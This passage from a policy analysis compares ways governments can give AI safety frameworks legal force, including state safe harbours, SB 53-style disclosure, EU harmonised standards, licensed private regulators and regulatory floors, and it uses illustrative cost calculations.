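Rechecking would be easier under the White House Accord, which has only six signatories, because a second team could repeat part of every audit. If each company had only a one-in-five chance of a second audit, there would be about a 26% chance (0.8 to the power of 6) that nobody got one in a given year. But the signatories are appointing their own auditors, and nothing the White House has published provides for anyone to repeat the auditors' work.

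## What can regulators do?

Assigning auditors at random, as Gujarat does, is one of the stronger steps a regulator could take. Most governments have started with milder steps for AI. They refer to existing frameworks in their laws, require developers to publish their own policies, or give legal weight to standards that private committees write. These choices affect how far rival frameworks converge and how strict they become. They also affect the risk of capture, because firms gain more by shaping a framework once the law relies on it.

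### Naming a framework in law

Lawmakers can steer firms towards a framework by offering a safe harbour, meaning legal protection for firms that follow it. The Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, which took effect in January 2026, includes one. *Incentives or Obligations?*, Fryc's article for the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, describes it as a defence for firms that comply with NIST's framework. The Act's wording is narrower. A firm escapes liability if it discovers a violation through an internal review and "substantially complies" with the latest version of NIST's companion document on generative AI, or with another recognised framework.

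A firm can also escape liability by discovering the violation through testing or a complaint, without following any framework. A firm that already tests its products therefore gains little by adopting NIST's document. Most of the prohibitions that apply to private firms also require intent. If a hospital's software ranked minority patients too low through carelessness, the hospital would probably not have broken the Texas rule on discrimination, so it would need no defence. Only the attorney general can sue, and must first give the firm 60 days to fix the violation.

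The Texas defence is therefore unlikely to do much for convergence. It does reward firms for looking for their own violations, which a defence based only on paperwork would not. But the clause doesn't expressly require a firm to fix what it finds.

Colorado's original AI Act, passed in 2024, went further. Besides offering a defence, it required firms that used AI for important decisions, such as hiring or lending, to run a risk management programme in line with NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or another recognised framework. Firms could use such a programme to demonstrate "reasonable care", according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026).

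Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement law on 14 May 2026, about six weeks before those duties were due to start. According to *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, by the privacy campaign group EPIC, the new law drops the duty to avoid algorithmic discrimination and the requirements for risk management programmes, impact assessments and reports to the attorney general. Firms must still tell people about automated decisions that affect them. People can correct wrong personal information and, in some cases, ask a human to reconsider a decision.

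If software rejects a job applicant because of a wrong employment date, the applicant could have it corrected under Colorado's new statute, but the employer no longer has to run a programme that might have caught the error earlier. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) says the new statute takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by xAI delays it. Because legislators replaced the original act before its duties began, Colorado offers little evidence of how firms would have applied either framework.

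### Standards as evidence in court

Courts can give a framework legal weight even where no statute names it. In a negligence case, the claimant has to show that the firm took less care than a reasonable firm would, and many American courts let both sides cite industry standards as evidence. Fryc argues that frameworks such as NIST's are therefore becoming legal requirements in practice. The decisions Fryc cites on industry standards come from older fields, in cases about a school playground, a cruise ship and several vehicles, so the argument is mainly a prediction about how judges will treat AI.

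A firm that follows a standard has weaker protection in court than it would under a safe harbour. Suppose a patient sues a hospital whose software ranked her too low. The hospital could produce years of records kept according to NIST's framework. The patient's lawyers could reply that the hospital's own tests had shown a high error rate for people over 80, and that nobody acted on the results. Fryc notes that following industry standards usually helps a company avoid punitive damages, but cites exceptions in which the company knew about a remaining danger or resisted a safer design.

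Judges can also find that a whole industry is careless. In 1932 a federal appeals court held the owners of two tugs liable for barges lost in a storm, because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Most tug owners didn't supply radios at the time.

This makes a lax standard less useful to firms in court than it would be under a safe harbour. But courts act only after someone has suffered harm and found the money to sue, and others may learn little from a verdict against one hospital about what error rate would have been acceptable.

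Legislators in Illinois, Maryland and Vermont have proposed replacing this uncertainty with a safe harbour from product liability claims. To qualify, a developer would have to test its system in line with "industry best practices" and send the attorney general a data sheet that includes the results. Developers would largely decide what those practices are, so the bills would give them a strong reason to keep them undemanding.

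### Making developers publish their own framework

The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) explains why California's SB 53 lets large frontier developers write their own frameworks. Officials who act early may entrench ineffective rules, while those who wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence. Developers, who have much of the expertise, design and disclose their own practices, and government bodies check the companies' claims.

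SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It requires developers to publish a framework, report serious incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers, and disclose whether and how they use national and international standards and industry best practice. New York's similar RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting critical incidents, and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

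A developer can meet the two states' different deadlines by reporting to both within 72 hours. The states' different definitions of an incident are harder to deal with, because a developer could report everything New York requires and still miss something California requires. California's SB 53 lets state officials accept reports made under a federal rule if that rule is at least as demanding.

Disclosure makes frameworks easier to compare, but SB 53 also rewards vague promises because it penalises developers for breaking their own frameworks. A developer that promises to test every new model for ten named dangers breaks the law if it skips one, whereas a rival that promises "appropriate testing" may not break it by skipping the same test. Developers can also change their frameworks if they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. The public can still criticise a vague framework.

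Illinois's SB 315 requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The other two states have no such requirement. A developer could pass an audit while following a weak framework, and the result will depend partly on who chooses and pays the auditor.

The Carnegie report identifies three early decisions that will shape how California manages AI risk for years: which companies the law covers, how detailed their frameworks must be, and how officials sort through incident reports. The first decision is already difficult. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) points out that many such thresholds don't account for reasoning models, which gained much of their ability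 from extra training after the main run. Ball would regulate companies rather than individual models.

SB 53 does part of this, because its heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. But a company of that size would still fall outside the law if it reached the same abilities with less computing power. Starting in 2027, California's technology department must recommend changes to the definitions every year, but they would take effect only if legislators acted on them.

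The Carnegie report also recommends building more capacity to evaluate models and preparing for AI that fully automates AI research. Few people have the expertise for this work, and companies and governments compete for them. Of those who worked on the report, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar has since joined Anthropic, Dean Ball OpenAI, and Michael Chen California's emergency services office. Officials who want independent advice have a small group to choose from, though these moves don't establish capture.

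### Could federal law replace the state laws?

The White House wants one national framework instead of many state laws. Congress can override, or preempt, state law, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, threatened some states' broadband funding, and called for a legislative proposal to preempt state laws.

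An executive order can't repeal a state law, and states have continued to regulate AI. Illinois enacted its audit requirement seven months after the order, and New York had opened registration for developers by November 2026.

Federal preemption would end the differences between state laws, but its effect on safety would depend on what replaced them. If Congress overrode SB 53 and similar state laws without imposing its own duties, developers would have fewer rules to reconcile but would be bound mainly by promises such as those in the White House Accord. A federal law that included Illinois's audit requirement and New York's reporting deadline would be simpler and stricter than the current system in most states.

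Keeping the state laws could also let officials compare approaches. If California relies on disclosure and Illinois adds audits, officials can eventually see what each approach uncovers. The comparison won't be clean, because the same few companies operate in both states, but Congress would have more evidence than it has now.

### Europe's presumption of conformity

The European Union gives private standards more legal weight than the American state laws do. When the Commission cites a harmonised standard in the EU's Official Journal, providers that follow it gain a presumption of conformity with the legal duties it covers. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that public authorities then have to prove that the product does not comply. An annex to each standard matches its clauses to the legal requirements.

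The first harmonised standard under the AI Act is EN 18286, on quality management. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it took legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes the standard as covering the system a provider uses to manage its AI, in any sector.

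The Commission requested standards in ten areas, including quality management, risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. The supplier of a hospital's patient-ranking software can now use a standard to show that its quality management procedures meet the Act, but it has no such standard for the software's accuracy, which matters more to the patients.

The presumption of conformity strongly encourages convergence, because a provider that uses another method has to show on its own that it meets the law. It also makes the standard's text worth influencing. The Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001 for quality management, which shows that its reviews can change the result. The presumption may also spread European rules abroad, since a company that sells in Europe may prefer to run one quality system everywhere. But many companies already hold ISO certificates and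 may add EN 18286 only for their European products.

### How late standards delayed the law

CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament research service briefing. The remaining standards were still unfinished when it was updated in October 2026.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for the high-risk uses listed in the AI Act, such as hiring and ranking emergency patients, by sixteen months to 2 December 2027. Rules for AI built into regulated products, such as machines and medical devices, start on 2 August 2028. The regulation attributes the delay to missing standards and the slow creation of national authorities.

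Some effects of the delay will last beyond those dates. If a supplier lawfully puts one unit of a system on the market before the duties start, it can generally keep selling that system afterwards without meeting them. A significant change to the design ends this exemption. Suppliers therefore have a reason to launch early and then put off redesigns, including some that would make the system safer.

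Postponing a law because its standards are late also benefits anyone who wanted the law delayed. Some participants in JTC 21 suspected that large companies did. The regulation sets fixed dates that won't move automatically if the standards are late again, but companies know that legislators have already postponed the law once.

### Common specifications

As a fallback, the Commission can write the technical rules itself. These common specifications carry the same presumption of conformity as harmonised standards. *Article 41* of the AI Act allows them only if the Commission has asked a European standards body for a harmonised standard and the body has refused, missed the deadline, departed from the request, or paid too little attention to fundamental rights. The Commission must also have cited no suitable standard and expect none within a reasonable period.

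The committee's missed deadlines meet one of these conditions for most high-risk requirements. The Commission would still have to conclude that no standard was coming within a reasonable period, a phrase that leaves it a lot of discretion. It would then have to consult an advisory forum and put the draft to a committee of member states. If it later cited a harmonised standard on the same subject, it would have to repeal its own version.

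The fallback is stricter in one respect, because a provider that doesn't follow the common specifications has to justify its alternative and show that it is at least equivalent. The fallback also lets the Commission act if a standard on fairness is weak, since insufficient attention to fundamental rights is one of the grounds for using it. Yeung and Shaw's proposal to move value judgements out of private committees has a similar aim.

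The European Commission's power to adopt common specifications may be most useful as a threat. In the US, a proposed federal rule seems to have prompted generator makers to tighten their own standard. But according to MLex's *EU Commission not considering mandatory requirements despite AI standards delays*, officials told EU lawmakers that they were not considering common specifications, which made the threat less convincing.

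The fallback isn't available for the most capable models, because by October 2026 the Commission had not requested a harmonised standard for general-purpose models and so could not meet the first condition in Article 41. Providers rely instead on the code of practice, which gives no presumption of conformity. The 2026 regulation also removed the Commission's power to approve such codes through a formal legal act, on the ground that their legal effect was limited. If the Commission wants a credible threat against frontier developers, it could start by requesting a standard with a deadline.

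### Licensing private regulators

Hadfield and Clark propose licensed private regulators and would require every AI company to buy the services of one. Ball also proposes competing private bodies that the government would authorise and oversee, but developers could choose whether to join. A developer that met a body's higher standard of care would be protected from lawsuits over harm that users caused by misusing its models.

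Ball argues that government regulators are unlikely to adapt quickly enough, and that nobody yet knows which approach to oversight works best. Private bodies could try different tests, costs and methods of verification. They could also pass safety information between developers, who might break antitrust law if they shared it directly. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against a race to the bottom.

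Any voluntary scheme of this kind must balance the protection it offers developers against the work it requires of them. In an invented example, a developer expects lawsuits over misuse to cost it $40 million a year. Joining a strict private body would cost $60 million in tests and delays, and joining a lenient one would cost $15 million. If the government licenses only the strict body, the developer stays out. If it licenses both, and both give the same protection, the developer joins the lenient one and saves $25 million. The government therefore needs to set minimum conditions for licensing these bodies, and those conditions must cost developers less than the lawsuits they would avoid.

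Protecting certified developers from lawsuits shifts risk to the public. If a fraudster used a certified developer's model to empty someone's bank account, the victim might lose the chance to sue the developer and have a claim only against a criminal nobody can find. The protection makes sense if certification prevents more harm than the threat of lawsuits would have. That is hard to judge while courts have decided so few cases about AI misuse. If courts rarely held developers responsible, the protection would give them little reason to get certified.

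Private regulators also need an incentive to inspect companies carefully. In *Both Eyes Open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) compared ways of paying them using evolutionary game theory, which models how strategies spread when people copy the most successful ones. One way is a bounty, which a regulator receives only when it catches unsafe behaviour. They warn that bounties fail because companies learn to behave well under careful regulators and badly under careless ones, so careful regulators catch no violations and earn nothing.

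They recommend always paying regulators unless the government finds that they missed a danger they should have caught. The table gives an invented example in which a thorough inspection costs the regulator $1 million more than a superficial one, and the payment is $3 million. The example also assumes that companies behave safely only under thorough regulators, and that the government discovers half of the dangers that superficial regulators miss.

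| | Thorough regulator earns | Superficial regulator earns |
|---|---|---|
| Payment only for catching unsafe behaviour | −$1 million | $0 |
| Payment unless the government finds a missed danger | $2 million | $1.5 million |

The recommended method depends on the government's own checks. In general, thorough work pays when

q × R > c

where q is the chance that the government discovers a missed danger, R is the payment, and c is the extra cost of a thorough inspection. Here q has to exceed one third. If the government found only a fifth of missed dangers, the superficial regulator would earn $2.4 million and come out ahead. Private regulators can therefore take over much of the inspection work, but the government still needs inspectors who are good enough to catch their mistakes.

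The government would find it much harder to discover that a regulator had missed a danger of AI-assisted biological attacks than a danger in hospital software, because it might learn of the first only after a disaster. Officials could instead give regulators models with known dangerous abilities and see which regulators find them. Regulators would then have to treat every model as a possible test.

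### A common floor

A government could also give legal force to a common minimum standard, like those researchers have proposed for cyberattacks and automated AI research. Where officials can settle on a test, a minimum standard makes frameworks converge on the most important results without forcing hospitals and frontier developers to use the same management system.

The usual worry is that developers above a regulatory floor will drop to it. Suppose six developers have safeguards that score 2, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 9 out of 10, an average of 5.5. A floor of 5 raises the two weakest to 5 and the average to about 6.2. If the two strongest developers then drop to 5, the average falls to about 5.2, below the original 5.5.

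For some dangers, the lowest score matters more than the average. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack, for example, can choose the least protected model. The lowest score rises from 2 to 5 in both cases. The objection is stronger for hospitals, because patients at a hospital that relaxed its standards would be worse off and would gain nothing from improvements elsewhere.

A floor also concentrates lobbying on a single number. Developers would all want it low enough for their next model to pass, and they might agree on that more easily than on anything else. Officials could reduce the problem by publishing each draft with the results current models would get, so that outsiders could see whether any would fail.

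No American federal agency has the power to set minimum requirements for frontier developers. A state could include them in a law like SB 53. The European Commission could include them in a standard or common specification after making the necessary request.

### Accepting compliance with other rules

Regulators can reduce duplication without merging rules by accepting compliance with one set as compliance with another. The EU's 2026 regulation does this in several places. A product that meets the EU's general cybersecurity law for digital products also counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements where the two overlap. Makers of machinery that contains AI can use AI Act standards until machinery standards cover the same subject.

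The regulation also lets the Commission limit some of the AI Act's duties where product safety laws already give equal or better protection. The Commission has to specify which systems and duties this covers by 2 August 2027, and it may not reduce the overall level of protection. This could spare medical device makers from documenting the same risk twice.

Whether two rules are equivalent is easier to judge on paper than in practice. A rule on medical devices may cover injuries thoroughly but discrimination hardly at all, so a regulator that treated it as equivalent to a broader law could lose the broader law's protection against discrimination. The regulation guards against this by basing equivalence on particular requirements instead of whole laws.

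If countries relied on one shared test of a frontier model, they would save time and keep dangerous information with fewer people, but they would all miss whatever that test missed. They could instead agree to accept each other's results while still letting each country run a few tests of its own.

### Public contracts and grants

A government can set conditions for its own suppliers without regulating the rest of the market. Britain helped to spread Cyber Essentials by requiring it of some government suppliers. A public hospital system could refuse to buy patient-ranking software unless the supplier reported error rates by age group on the same set of past cases. Its suppliers would then all measure the same thing, and private hospitals could ask for the same figures at no extra cost.

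Contract conditions work best when the government has many suppliers to choose from. Only a few companies sell the most capable models, and an agency that needs one may waive the conditions. Officials also buy for their own purposes, so a defence ministry will care about reliability and secrecy but has less reason to pay for tests of how a model treats job applicants.

Grants can address capture more directly by paying for people who represent the public to sit on standards committees. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) records that the consumer organisation ANEC and its experts took part in the work on EN 18286 from the beginning, when participants tend to have the most influence.

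EU funding is fairly limited, though. The StandICT programme has given more than €7 million to over 900 European standards experts, or about €7,800 each, which might pay for some travel and a few weeks of work. The programme covers IT standards in general and aims to put Europeans in leading positions on international bodies, so it isn't mainly a fund for public-interest groups. The Commission also gives grants to CEN and CENELEC, which they can use to make standard-setting more inclusive.

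Hiring a full-time expert for each of the ten areas in which the Commission requested standards would cost only €1 million a year, if each expert costs €100,000. Companies might object that the government was packing the committee. To address this, an independent foundation could choose the experts and guarantee their funding for several years, so that they had no reason to please either side. The experts would still lack a vote on the final text unless CEN and CENELEC changed their rules.

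### Do legal rules make early mistakes permanent?

The main objection to safe harbours is that they preserve weak rules. A firm with legal protection for following a framework gains nothing legally by doing more, and it may oppose any revision that adds work. The framework's writers also come under pressure not to add requirements, because each one could expose existing users to lawsuits. American product safety law can similarly leave an adequate voluntary standard in place when a better one is possible.

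How serious the problem becomes depends partly on how the law refers to the framework.

| What the law refers to | Example | Who controls the content |
|---|---|---|
| The latest version of a named document | NIST's generative AI document, in Texas | NIST |
| Any "recognised" framework | Texas, and Colorado's original act | The frameworks' writers, and courts that decide which ones count |
| A framework that an official designates | A New York bill, S 1169, as an alternative to NIST's framework | The attorney general |
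| "Industry best practices" | Bills in Illinois, Maryland and Vermont | Largely the industry |
| A dated edition | EN 18286:2026, in the EU | CEN and CENELEC, subject to the Commission's decision to cite it |

Referring to the latest version of a framework keeps a law up to date, but the legislature gives up control over the law's content. If NIST cut topics from its generative AI document, as the White House has directed it to do in the main framework, the Texas defence would change without a vote in the Texas legislature. Accepting other recognised frameworks gives firms some protection against this, because they could switch to ISO/IEC 42001, but it also lets them choose whichever framework has the weakest requirements.

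Ohio's 2018 cybersecurity law gives firms a defence against some data breach claims if they follow one of several frameworks, including NIST's and ISO/IEC 27001. When the publisher revises a framework, firms must adopt the new version within a year to keep the defence. This is a reasonable compromise between letting firms rely on an old edition indefinitely and removing their protection immediately. An AI law could use a shorter period and also require that the firm did not know of the danger and had published its test results.

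If regulators require a single test and choose the wrong one, every firm will make the same mistake, and nobody will be using a better test that would reveal it. Waiting to require one also does harm, because buyers and regulators cannot compare firms that use different tests.

Suppose that officials who choose a test now have a 40% chance of picking a bad one, and that the chance falls to 10% if they wait two years. A bad test costs 10 a year until someone replaces it, and having no common test costs 5 a year. If a replacement takes T years, the expected costs are

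- acting now: 0.4 × 10 × T = 4T
- waiting: (2 × 5) + (0.1 × 10 × T) = 10 + T

In an example with invented numbers, acting now leads to a smaller loss than waiting if officials can replace a bad test within about 3.3 years. With a one-year review, the loss is 4 from acting and 11 from waiting. With a five-year review, ISO's usual interval, the loss is 20 from acting and 15 from waiting. The speed of revision may therefore matter as much as the quality of the first draft.

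Governments could therefore put expiry dates in AI rules, or at least require frequent reviews. But firms could use each review to lobby. If the old rule lapses when nobody agrees on a new version, firms that dislike it can win by prolonging the argument. If a stricter government rule takes its place, they have a good reason to agree on a replacement in time. In Europe, common specifications could serve as this fallback if the Commission drafted them before the deadline.
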